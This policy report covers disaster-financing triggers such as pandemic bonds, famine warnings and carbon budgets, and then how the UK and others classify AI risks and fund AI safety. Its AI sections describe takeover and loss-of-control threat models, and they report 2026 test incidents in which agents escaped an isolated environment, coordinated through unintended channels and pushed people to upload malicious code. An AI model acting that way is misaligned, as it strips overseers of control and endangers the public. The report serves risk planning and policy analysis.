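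China reported the COVID-19 outbreak on 31 December 2019, so the 12 weeks ended on 24 March. The firm that checked the conditions then needed two weeks of data to measure growth. It reported on 17 April that the outbreak had met every condition, eleven weeks after WHO declared an international emergency. The payout was $195.84 million, the most the insurance could pay for a coronavirus. It consisted of all $150 million in the riskier class and a sixth of the $275 million in the safer one. On 27 April the steering body divided the money among 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each. They had received all of it by the end of September.

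This was far too slow for containment. An outbreak that doubles every week grows about 4,000-fold in 12 weeks. Meenan, in *The future of pandemic financing*, attributes the delay and much of the complexity to the growth condition. Early case counts fluctuate, so waiting longer gives a steadier estimate. The condition also made a payout less likely, which lowered the premiums. But he notes that the bonds might not have paid out for COVID-19 at all if the pattern of reported cases had been slightly different.

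The World Bank's pandemic bonds did not pay out for the Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in August 2018, although it killed almost 2,300 people there. The bonds required 20 deaths in a second country, and only four people died in neighbouring Uganda. Madhav and colleagues reply that the Bank designed the insurance for epidemics in several countries, so critics should have objected to its purpose rather than its calculations. That is fair to the designers, but it is still a poor purpose for a fund meant to stop outbreaks early. The facility's rules also barred payments for preparedness or to neighbours that the disease had not yet reached.

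The Bank argues that the money came early for the countries that received it. When the outbreak met the conditions, the poorest countries had reported 4,653 cases, or 0.62% of the world total. But as Meenan notes, those cases came from 59 countries, so there had been signs of a widespread crisis for some time. In addition, countries with few laboratories report few cases even when many people are infected.

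The Bank notes that the insurance paid out much more than the $107.2 million donors paid in premiums, but this partly reflects bad luck for the investors. The premiums were about a quarter of the maximum cover, so the insurance was good value beforehand only if donors could expect to recover at least that share within three years.

The Center for Global Development objected that the Bank had little need for insurance. The Bank can borrow cheaply, and its lending had changed by more than the bonds' maximum payout in eight of the previous nine years. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, privately compared the scheme to insuring his toaster. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, argued that the triggers had to be late and complicated to make a payout less likely.

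The best argument for the pandemic bonds is political. Clarke and Meusz point out in *The future of pandemic financing* that donors prefer to pay for suffering they can see, and that persuading them to pay for a pandemic that might never happen was "no small feat". They also fault the World Bank for giving the facility a second aim, creating a market in pandemic insurance, which it could achieve even while overpaying for cover. Jim Yong Kim, the Bank's president at the time, said the sum was the most the Bank could raise.

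Donors' insurance premiums would have been more useful in an outbreak if they had gone into the cash pool instead. The pool would have had an extra $107 million available in January 2020, whereas the insurance paid out $196 million between late April and September. The pool had already provided $61.4 million for two Ebola outbreaks in the Congo, transferring the money within days of approval. The Bank let the insurance lapse in July 2020 and closed the facility the following April.

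Similar insurance has worked well for earthquakes. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, a Caribbean insurance pool announced within hours that it would pay, because the trigger was essentially the earthquake's magnitude. No comparable measurement on the first day of an epidemic shows how bad it will become.

### Famine warnings in Somalia

A famine develops over months, which should leave time to prevent it. The US-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) and a UN-managed unit for Somalia began warning of a crisis there in August 2010. Over the next 11 months they issued 78 bulletins and gave more than 50 briefings to agencies and donors. In March 2011 they warned specifically of famine, according to FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012).

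The UN declared a famine in Somalia on 20 July 2011. By then donors had given $309 million to that year's appeal. A month later the total was $625 million, so they gave more in that month than in the previous seven. *The 2011 Famine in Somalia* (Seal and Bailey, 2013) puts the death toll at 258,000.

The declaration acted as an unofficial trigger, but it came very late. The UN's criteria for a famine are that more than 20% of households face extreme food shortages, more than 30% of children are acutely malnourished, and more than two people in every 10,000 die each day, or over 200 a day in an area with a million people. These criteria help distinguish famine from chronic hunger, but they measure harm that early action should have prevented.

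Better forecasts alone would not have solved this. One donor told Bailey that a February warning that a severe crisis would follow if the rains failed was "not useful to unlock resources", because donors wanted estimates of deaths. Politics mattered even more. Al Shabaab, an armed Islamist group, controlled much of southern Somalia, and American law exposed aid workers to prosecution if supplies reached the group. Funding for the region had halved since 2008. WFP had pulled out in January 2010, and al Shabaab then banned it from returning. An automatic payment would have avoided the donors' hesitation, but agencies would still have needed access, staff and legal protection to use the money.

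Governments of affected countries can also interfere with the indicator. A trigger that depends on a government's own figures is unreliable if that government is unwilling to publish bad news. Examples in Bailey's *Managing Famine Risk* include Ethiopia, which routinely revised down its estimates of how much food aid it needed, and Niger, whose president denied the 2005 crisis and said his people looked well fed.

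Donors responded better to the 2017–18 drought. Refugees International's *We Were Warned* reports that they took a "no regret" approach, increasing aid without waiting for a declaration and trusting field offices to make quick decisions. The organization credits this approach with saving many lives, but found that donors were slow again in the next major drought, despite more than a year of warnings. The approach had depended on people who remembered 2011, and no rule required their successors to repeat it.

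### Payments on forecasts

Formal rules can also fail, even for a slow hazard. African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency, insures governments against drought and pays when a model of rainfall and crops indicates that enough people are affected. In 2016 the model failed to detect a drought in Malawi that left more than six million people needing food aid, because it was based on a slower-growing maize than many farmers had planted. The agency agreed in November to pay about $8 million, seven months after Malawi's president declared a national disaster.

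Evaluations of forecast-based payments are generally encouraging. Burke, Balana and Clingain's *Acting before disaster strikes* randomly assigned households in northeast Nigeria to receive cash either before a flood or after its peak. Those paid early resorted less to harmful ways of coping, prepared more and invested more in productive assets, such as tools or animals. WFP reports better food security and mental health among people who received early cash in Nepal and Bangladesh, though it warns that acting before a flood makes it harder to pick the right recipients.

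In a survey soon after a flood, people who have already received their money will naturally look better off than people still waiting for it. In *Fast Action for Floods*, Adusumalli, Batmunkh and colleagues therefore set out to test whether payment within days brings greater benefits than the same sum months later, or only brings the same benefits sooner. There is good reason to expect some real gain, because families with early cash can buy food before prices rise and avoid expensive loans (Mercy Corps, *Anticipatory Action*, 2026).

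The evidence for early action is stronger for sudden hazards than for slow ones. According to Mercy Corps, much of the best evidence comes from randomized trials on floods. The Anticipation Hub, a network for people who work on early action, reviewed 16 studies, half of them on drought, and found that early payments consistently improved food consumption. But while some of the studies were randomized trials, others simply compared groups after the event and cannot rule out that the groups differed from the start.

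### Harms with no starting date

Climate change and antimicrobial resistance have no obvious moment at which an emergency fund could pay out. The UK's Climate Change Act instead works to a timetable, with the government setting each five-year emissions limit, known as a carbon budget, about twelve years before it takes effect. The Climate Change Committee, an independent body of experts, recommends the level of each budget and reports to Parliament every year on progress. Ministers can reject the recommended level, but they must explain why. They must also publish policies for meeting each budget, and they can change a budget only if circumstances have changed significantly.

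Courts can enforce the duty to plan. In July 2022 the High Court ruled that the government's net zero strategy was unlawful. Among other failings, officials had not told the minister that the policies they could quantify would deliver only about 95% of the cuts needed for the 2033–37 carbon budget. The government wrote a new plan, which the court also found unlawful in May 2024, and published another in October 2025. Judges can make ministers improve a plan but can't order them to build projects such as wind farms, and the Act sets aside no money for building them.

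The best evidence that the Act changed a decision comes from the budget for 2023–27. In 2011 the Treasury and the business department resisted the committee's recommended level. The cabinet accepted it but promised a review. In 2014 ministers left it unchanged after the committee advised that there was no legal or economic case for loosening it. Without the Act, the ministers who wanted a weaker limit would have found it much easier to get one.

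Britain also met its first three carbon budgets, but that is weaker evidence, because the recession after 2008 cut emissions and power companies had several reasons to give up coal. *The impact of strategic climate legislation* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2021) reports interviews with 33 people with experience of the Act, who credited it with giving policy a clear long-term direction. People who work with a law may overrate it, and interviews cannot show what would have happened without it.

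The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 covers far more than climate but imposes weaker duties. Public bodies must consider the long-term effects of what they do, set objectives that contribute to seven national goals, such as a healthier Wales, and take all reasonable steps to meet those objectives. A Future Generations Commissioner can review their work and make recommendations, which public bodies must follow unless they have a good reason not to. The commissioner cannot block a decision or impose a fine. In 2019 a High Court judge refused to let a challenge to a school closure proceed under the Act, describing its duties as vague and aspirational.

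Supporters often point to the M4 relief road, a motorway around Newport that would have cost at least £1.4 billion. The commissioner opposed it, and the first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled it in June 2019. But he cited the cost as well as the environmental damage, and a planning inspector who had considered the same Act had recommended building the road. Because the duty can support either decision, it probably influences how officials argue more than what they decide. In 2020 the Auditor General for Wales found that public bodies were applying the Act's principles but would have to apply them better to change their culture.

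The carbon budgets constrain ministers more because each is a single number that anyone can check. A similar law for "the long term" in general would need such a number for each harm.

### Fitting the commitment to the hazard

A threshold is too high if the harm grows beyond what the response can handle before the money takes effect. Suppose health workers can contain an outbreak of up to 10,000 cases, and cases double every week. If money takes five weeks to have an effect, the threshold can be no higher than 10,000/2⁵, or about 310 cases. If it takes 12 weeks, the fund must act at the second case. A fund for containment therefore needs a very low threshold, cheap first steps and a tolerance for false alarms. The pandemic bonds were better suited to helping countries pay for an epidemic that had already spread.

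If a harm grows by 5% a year and the response takes ten years, the threshold for starting the response can be as high as 61% of the worst tolerable level. Another year of delay lowers that threshold only to 58%. How quickly the money is paid matters much less here than whether the commitment will survive several changes of government.

If damage can become unavoidable before anyone sees it, the indicator should measure its cause. Carbon budgets limit emissions, which respond to policy decades before temperatures do. For antimicrobial resistance, the equivalent is antibiotic use. The UK's 2024 action plan aims to cut human antibiotic use by 5% from its 2019 level by 2029, but ministers have no legal duty to meet the target.

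Drought falls between these cases because forecasts improve as the season goes on. Bailey recommends releasing money in stages. A small sum at the first warning pays for planning and for work that is useful even if the rains come, and larger sums follow at agreed points, such as a failed rainy season.

Unlike thresholds, reserves are most at risk when there is no crisis. In 2012 Congress voted to take $6.25 billion over nine years from the Prevention and Public Health Fund, largely to help pay doctors who treat older patients. Starting in 2006, California spent about $200 million on mobile hospitals and stockpiles of ventilators and masks. In 2011 it stopped paying for their upkeep to save less than $6 million a year, and it had given the hospitals away by the time COVID-19 arrived.

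Insurance has an advantage because the money belongs to investors until the trigger is met, so a finance minister cannot spend it earlier. A government with a cash reserve could get some of the same protection by requiring a public vote and a repayment date before anyone withdraws money for another purpose. Similarly, the Climate Change Act lets ministers who overshoot one carbon budget borrow no more than 1% of the next.

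## How governments classify AI risks by speed of onset

Artificial intelligence could cause both sudden and gradual catastrophes, so its place in a government's risk documents depends on which kind officials have in mind. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls them decisive and accumulative in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). A decisive catastrophe is sudden, such as a takeover by an AI system that people cannot stop. An accumulative one grows out of smaller harms, such as disinformation, surveillance, insecure software and lost jobs, which weaken institutions until they collapse under a shock they could once have survived. That final collapse may be quick, so a government that watches only for emergencies would notice an accumulative catastrophe very late.

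*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) distinguishes six risks. The table adds a rough onset speed for each and shows where the UK government covers it.

| Risk | Rough onset speed | UK coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attack | Minutes for a chemical release, weeks to months for an epidemic | National Risk Register |
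| Cyber attack | Minutes to days | National Risk Register |
| Sudden loss of control | Perhaps hours to weeks | The science department's own AI risk register |
| Gradual loss of control | Years to decades | Missing from the AI chapter of the *Chronic Risks Analysis* |
| Environmental damage | Years to decades | A mention of energy use in that chapter |
| Geopolitical conflict | Years of rivalry, then possibly a sudden war | A mention of a possible AI arms race in that chapter |

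Chin chose the first three because AI companies typically test their models for the capabilities behind them. Those three are also the fastest, so company testing already leans towards sudden harm. One reason is that a biological attack involves a direct chain of events: a model has dangerous knowledge, someone uses it to make and release a pathogen, and people fall ill. A company can test a model for that knowledge before releasing it. But no test of a single model will reveal harm that comes from thousands of firms and public bodies each handing over a little more work to AI.

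### Attacks that use AI

Cyber attacks are the easiest sudden AI risk to take seriously, because models are improving quickly and criminals have an obvious use for them. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK body that tests advanced models, found that the length of hacking tasks these models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Most recent models were well above that trend. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, reported these results to Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026). If that rate continues, task length will grow about 28-fold in two years, the period over which the register assesses attacks, so an estimate based on today's models could soon be out of date.

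*AI minister Kanishka Narayan says major UK cyberattack is inevitable* (Ingham, 2026) reports that by October the minister considered a major AI cyber attack on the UK inevitable. In late November hackers attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and benefits. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reports that Andy Burnham, the prime minister, thought the speed and nature of the attack suggested the hackers had used AI tools, though investigations were still under way.

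The main objection is that defenders have the same tools. Two government pilots had helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in public systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Which side gains more probably depends on how quickly hospitals, water companies and other slow-moving organizations repair the flaws AI finds. An attack would also have to be unusually bad, perhaps disabling several essential services at once, to kill as many people as a pandemic.

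A biological attack could kill far more people. The concern is that a model could give a small group expertise that used to take years of training. Sceptics reply that the group would still have to obtain materials, grow the pathogen and release it without being caught or infected. Chin wrote in September 2025 that nobody had credibly claimed that models were suggesting previously unknown routes to a bioweapon. This is only modestly reassuring, because an attacker who gets enough help with a known route doesn't need a new one, and models have improved a great deal since then.

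### Sudden loss of control

The argument for sudden loss of control is that a capable enough AI system could behave well during tests and evade control later, copying itself to other computers faster than people could respond. Developers train AI systems to pursue tasks for hours or days with little supervision, but they cannot yet be sure what goals a system has learned. A system is more likely to achieve almost any goal if nobody shuts it down and it has more computing power and money, so it could have reason to evade control.

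Events in the summer of 2026 support parts of this argument. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself reported that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had gone beyond what their operators intended. According to Narayan, one agent exploited a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through channels nobody had meant them to have. Some agents tried to get people to act for them, for instance by uploading malicious code to the internet.

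Narayan also gave reasons to interpret the incidents cautiously. All of them happened during testing or development, sometimes after staff had deliberately reduced the safeguards. Some agents had impossible tasks, and others had instructions describing a simulation and still believed it after reaching the real internet. He thought existing security practices and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. The incidents show that agents can get past weak barriers while pursuing a task, but they are much weaker evidence that an agent would try to keep power for itself.

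However, more capable agents could make existing security practices inadequate. AISI told Prime Minister Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham warned of a "tipping point" at which AI improves itself with little or no human involvement. If that happened, a dangerous system could follow the first worrying incident before any new safeguard was ready.

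Loss of control also comes in degrees. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organization Apollo Research, distinguish bounded loss of control, which people could still contain, from strict loss of control, which would be permanent. They argue that society could drift into a state of vulnerability, in which AI systems have enough access and capability to cause either kind, and that a malfunction or a badly chosen goal could then trigger it. On this view, a sudden loss of control follows a long latent period, which offers most of the opportunities to prevent it.

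### Gradual loss of control

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do most of that work, institutions will have less reason to look after human interests, and people could lose control even if every system does exactly what its owner asks.

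Competition drives the process. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government may likewise fear falling behind a rival. People who lose influence in one area also find it harder to defend their influence in another, since companies that no longer depend on workers can still lobby for laws that suit them. The UK raises roughly two-fifths of its revenue from income tax and national insurance, which come mostly from earnings. A government that raised most of its money from a few AI companies would have to listen closely to them. Oil states are a partial precedent, because governments funded by oil rather than by taxpayers often have less need to bargain with the public.

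There are several good objections. Earlier waves of automation also removed much of the work people did, yet people found new jobs and in many countries gained political rights. If AI systems do what their users want, people could ask them to help spot the problem and organize against it. And if a small group of owners kept control of the machines, that would be a terrible concentration of power, but some humans would still be in control.

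The first objection is weaker if AI can also do the new jobs. The second assumes that people who see the danger can act together, and the history of climate policy gives little reason to count on that. The third is largely right about the early stages, though competition may put owners under the same pressure to hand over decisions. Much therefore depends on whether voters and governments could still reverse the process once they understood it. Nobody can know that now, but workers' share of national income and the share of tax that comes from earnings would give some warning.

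### Where the UK puts AI

The AI chapter of the *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers many slower harms. Biased training data can lead to unfair decisions, and criminals can use AI to commit fraud and produce images of child sexual abuse. The chapter also discusses privacy, copyright, disinformation, energy use, inequality and the power of a few large technology companies. Looking further ahead, officials considered how many jobs AI might displace and whether an arms race would make international agreement harder.

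Two of the chapter's links lead to acute risks, because AI could help attackers design bioweapons or carry out more sophisticated cyber attacks. The UK Government also acknowledges in its definition of the risk that AI could advance faster than safety measures. But the chapter contains no scenario in which people lose control of AI, suddenly or gradually. Omitting gradual loss of control is a serious gap in a chapter on long-term AI risk, even by its own standards. The chapter treats lower income tax receipts as a budget problem, without discussing what might happen to taxpayers' political influence.

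In his answer of 25 February 2026, Jarvis pointed to a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which includes loss-of-control scenarios among risks to national security, defence, the economy and society. The department that knows most about AI has considered loss of control, but local emergency planners and companies work from the national register.

The same parliamentary questioner had asked how the government coordinated its preparations for loss of control. Narayan replied on 5 March that AISI was studying whether models could evade human control and whether they were inclined to misbehave, and that the government was funding outside research through the Alignment Project. He said ministers would legislate if evidence showed serious gaps. He did not name a coordinating body, exercise or response plan, though the question was about these.

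The UK's July 2026 National Risk Register added entries for cyber attacks on data centres, water companies and police systems, and for accidental disruption to data infrastructure. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the register gives each type of attack a 5 to 25% chance of happening within two years and a moderate impact, which means up to 200 deaths.

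None of the additions the government announced concerns loss of control. The classified assessment may contain a loss-of-control scenario, because the UK government leaves some highly sensitive risks out of the public version. Including one there would help ministers and officials with access, but not a hospital or electricity company deciding what to prepare for.

### Whether loss of control belongs in the register

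There is a reasonable case for treating AI as a chronic risk. AI is a technology, not an event, and it affects fraud, terrorism, cyber attacks and many other risks that already have their own entries in the register. Departments must now consider AI whenever they update those entries. A separate AI entry could count the same harm twice. For example, the register already includes a national power outage, and hospitals would need generators whether a runaway AI system or a storm shut down the electricity grid.

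Loss of control is also very hard to score. The House of Lords Library describes the pathways to it as theoretical and its likelihood and impact as uncertain. A register that included every theoretical catastrophe would be of little use to a county emergency planner.

However, relying on the argument about consequences repeats the mistake officials made when they planned for every pandemic as if it were influenza. After a loss of control, a plan for a power cut would cover hospitals' need for generators, but it wouldn't cover finding every copy of the system, persuading or ordering cloud computing companies in several countries to shut down servers, or keeping emergency services running without AI tools they no longer trusted.

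Officials included a major digital outage in the register's risk matrix even though they put its likelihood anywhere from 1% to over 25% and its impact anywhere from moderate to catastrophic. The older method usually included a hazard if its yearly chance was at least 1 in 100,000. It is hard to believe that loss of control of AI falls below that level when the prime minister and the government's own testing body warn about it in public. The head of MI5, the domestic security service, has also spoken of AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control", as a peer reminded ministers in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*.

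The government's own policy has moved in this direction. In September Narayan announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and one to build the capability to respond to incidents involving AI agents. In October the Cabinet Office said that a major incident of this kind could unfold faster and spread more widely than the incidents governments usually plan for. It also said it would consider loss of control in the rules that accompany the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In November Burnham set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. A discrete, fast-moving incident that needs a response team closely fits the official definition of an acute risk.

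The government could keep AI in the *Chronic Risks Analysis* and add one loss-of-control scenario to the register, just as it treats antimicrobial resistance as chronic and a pandemic as acute. A bounded loss of control would be more useful as the scenario, because responders could do something about it. For example, they might plan for an agent that has spread to servers in several countries and is disrupting payments while its developer tries to shut it down. The chapter on chronic AI risk would then need to cover gradual loss of control, since the emergency scenario would not.

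### What 272 experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest attempt to compare AI risks. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. In late 2025, 272 experts took part in three rounds and estimated how much harm each of 24 AI risks would do over the next five years.

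If companies and governments carry on as they are, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If institutions adopt practical safety measures, five risks remain above 10%. Two of these could strike suddenly (dangerous AI capabilities, and weapons and cyber attacks), while the other three would mostly build up gradually (environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralization of power). Even with the safety measures, the experts gave each of the 24 risks a chance above 5%.

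Of the five risks the experts judged most severe, they rated "dangerous capabilities" the most likely to cause a catastrophe, at 21.5%. The category includes AI systems that can deceive, design weapons or spread themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or a system with the wrong goals. The experts put the likelihood for competition between developers or states at 16.6%.

Such figures are fairly easy to place on the UK likelihood scale because the study covers five years, the same period the register uses for non-malicious risks. The table also converts each figure to the two-year period used for attacks, assuming the chance is the same each year.

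| Estimate from the study | Chance over five years | UK band | Chance over two years | UK band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 4 | 9.2% | 4 |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 4 | 7.0% | 4 |
| Level that 18 risks reach without new safety measures | 10% | 4 | 4.1% | 3 |
| Level that all 24 risks exceed even with safety measures | 5% | 4 | 2.0% | 3 |

The study's five-year figures for AI risks are not directly comparable with the likelihood band for a pandemic, mainly because of how the study defines a catastrophe. The figures put all 24 AI risks in at least that band, even with safety measures, but the study counts a risk as catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilization-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. These are very different levels of harm. American agencies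 commonly value preventing a death at around $10 million, which makes a million deaths equivalent to about $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. A loss of $100 billion is less than a thousandth of annual world output, which is more than $100 trillion.

Unemployment, fraud or environmental damage could plausibly cost $100 billion without killing many people. The estimates for gradual harms may therefore describe much milder outcomes than those for weapons, even though both are labelled "catastrophic". Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels might not be equivalent and that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to measure.

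The study also covers the whole world, while the register covers only the UK. The UK has a little under 1% of the world's people, so its proportional share of a million deaths would be about 8,400, far above the register's threshold of roughly 1,000 for a catastrophic risk. Its share of a $100 billion loss would be about £2.5 billion, which would rate one level below catastrophic. A global catastrophe might also miss the UK altogether, or hit it unusually hard because so many of its services depend on digital systems.

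The results also depend on who took part. People who have chosen to work on AI risk are likely to be more worried about it than other experts, and many of this study's panel members were also authors of the paper, though a separate core team designed the study. In an earlier forecasting tournament, held in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster, someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 0.38%. Neither group was necessarily right, and both answered before the recent advances, but an eightfold gap is enough to move a risk by one or more bands.

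Averages also hide disagreement. If four-fifths of a panel gave a risk a 2% chance of catastrophe and the rest gave it 45%, the mean would be 10.6%, which is close to no one's estimate. Saeri and colleagues describe their results as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies, and use 10% only as a convenient threshold for comparison.

A reader also cannot add the risks up, because the categories overlap. An AI-assisted bioweapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so one disaster might account for part of several estimates. Eighteen risks of 10% each would imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe within five years if they were independent.

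The study is still useful to people who compile risk registers because it shows that a large group of specialists can put numbers on loss of control, unemployment and concentrated power using one scale and one time horizon. The UK has declined to do this for any chronic risk. A government running its own version could ask about deaths and costs separately, define catastrophe as its register does, and publish the spread of answers as well as the mean. It should also ask about the next twenty years, because five years is a short time to judge a gradual loss of control.

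### What AI laws treat as catastrophic

Laws on advanced AI focus more clearly on sudden harm than the experts did. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model contributes, in a "single incident", to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, committed certain serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

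SB 53's threshold is far lower than a million deaths, so the law covers many events that would not count as catastrophes in the Delphi study. But the words "single incident" exclude almost every gradual harm, however large. The law's definition of catastrophic risk would not include AI putting ten million people out of work over a decade, or a slow loss of human influence over government. It could include a single model escaping its developer's control.

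The European Union takes a broader approach in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily use to show they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most capable models must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Manipulation can happen gradually, and the code does not limit loss of control to a single incident. Developers must also consider whether their models pose other risks to society. The code's examples include concentration of power and harm to democratic processes.

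Speed nevertheless helps a risk qualify as systemic under the European code. Chin lists "high velocity" among the identifying characteristics, along with a tendency to cascade and damage that is hard to reverse. A slow risk can qualify on the last two. But a developer decides which additional risks are serious enough to assess in full, and it has little reason to volunteer to assess a harm that its competitors are also causing.

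US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. It would require developers to put advanced systems through a federal testing programme before release. Its list of "adverse AI incidents" includes loss of control, weaponization by foreign adversaries and threats to critical infrastructure, as well as significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition or healthy labour markets. Stix and colleagues note that the bill, the California law and the European code all address loss of control. The bill goes furthest on slow economic harm, although the term "incident" poorly describes a decade of falling wages, and a test before release could hardly detect one.

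| Law, code or bill | Main test | Gradual harms covered | Gradual harms left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Almost none | Job losses, concentrated power, disinformation, environmental damage |
| EU code of practice | Four named risks, plus others the developer identifies | Manipulation, and loss of control by degrees | Job losses, concentrated power and environmental damage, unless the developer judges them systemic |
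| AI Risk Evaluation Act | A list of incident types, with no minimum number of deaths | Erosion of civil liberties, competition and labour markets | Disinformation, environmental damage, growing dependence on AI |

British campaigners have also framed AI as an emergency. In March 2026, 11 MPs from three parties sponsored an amendment to the cyber security bill that would have created legal powers for "AI security or operational emergencies". Ministers would have had to report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment of the campaign group involved, describes this as the first time Parliament had considered binding powers over catastrophic AI risk. Calling a risk an emergency helps get a legislature's attention, but a law written for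 emergencies does not require ministers to act on harms that never become one.

Lawmakers have a practical reason to focus on incidents. A court can determine whether a particular model helped someone build a weapon, and a company can test for that beforehand. Proving that one developer caused a rise in unemployment or a loss of trust in elections would be much harder, because lawful decisions by thousands of other organizations also contributed. Taxation, employment law and competition policy are probably better tools for such harms than a safety law for AI developers.

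The weakness of that division of labour is that no institution has to track the combined effect. A competition authority can examine a merger and an employment ministry can pay for retraining, but neither is responsible for whether people are losing influence over their institutions. Collecting regular data would be a modest first step. In November 2025 Hawley and Senator Mark Warner proposed the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would make large companies and federal agencies report layoffs caused by AI to the Department of Labor. Companies might not know the true cause of a layoff, or might prefer to blame AI for ordinary cost-cutting. Even so, regular figures would give legislators a trend to follow, as ozone measurements and national emissions figures did for two earlier slow risks.

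## Deciding how much to spend on AI safety, and when

Most laws and risk registers that deal with AI catastrophes come with little money. Outside the AI companies, private donors fund much of the work to prevent these catastrophes.

### Who pays

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a small grant-making platform, covers 13 private funders. Its November figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026.

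| Funder | 2025 ($m) | Expected in 2026 ($m) | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Its own statements |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | An estimate; the foundation has not published a list of these grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | A target on a hiring page that Longview has since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | An upper limit that covers all its causes |
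| Astralis Foundation | Not given | 100 | A plan in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | A forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private communications |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 | Mostly estimates |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for more than half of the 2026 total. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September, says the organization was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding alone, up from $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Biosecurity is counted separately, at more than $150 million so far this year. Manifund, however, describes the $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks in general. Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives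 a different $1 billion figure, which covers everything Coefficient Giving funded in 2025, including global health.

These figures are commitments, which can take years to pay out. Coefficient's 2026 grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Part of the 2026 total will therefore pay salaries in 2028.

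Some money also appears in the table twice. Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, one of the five smaller funders, $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot makes grants of its own. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* is a $10 million call for proposals run with Macroscopic, so both funders might count the same grants. Manifund doubts that these overlaps change the overall picture, and the known ones are small compared with $1.85 billion.

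Public spending is smaller and harder to add up. The UK's AI Security Institute has had a budget of about £66 million a year. It also runs the Alignment Project, which Narayan said in March distributes up to £27 million and Manifund now puts at over £27 million. Not all of that money is public, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and two of the funders in the table contribute to the project. Separately, the UK government announced £115 million in September for biosecurity and AI incidents.

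The US Congress provided up to $10 million for a similar institute in fiscal 2024. A newer US programme, AI Forge, offers universities awards of about $1.5 million each for work on understanding and controlling AI. In 2025, the European Commission's AI Office invited bids for about €9 million of technical work on AI safety. These sums cover different years and purposes, so their total would mean little.

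AI companies may well spend more than all of these bodies, but they rarely report safety spending separately. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligence, but it disbanded the team responsible within a year. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a company that devotes 5% of its computing power to safety, but that figure is an assumption. Even a company that wanted to report its share accurately would struggle to measure it, because research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell.

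### How this differs from pandemic money

AI safety funding more than tripled in a year without a major AI disaster. It depends on a few donors, whereas American pandemic budgets depend on hundreds of legislators and have usually grown most after an outbreak.

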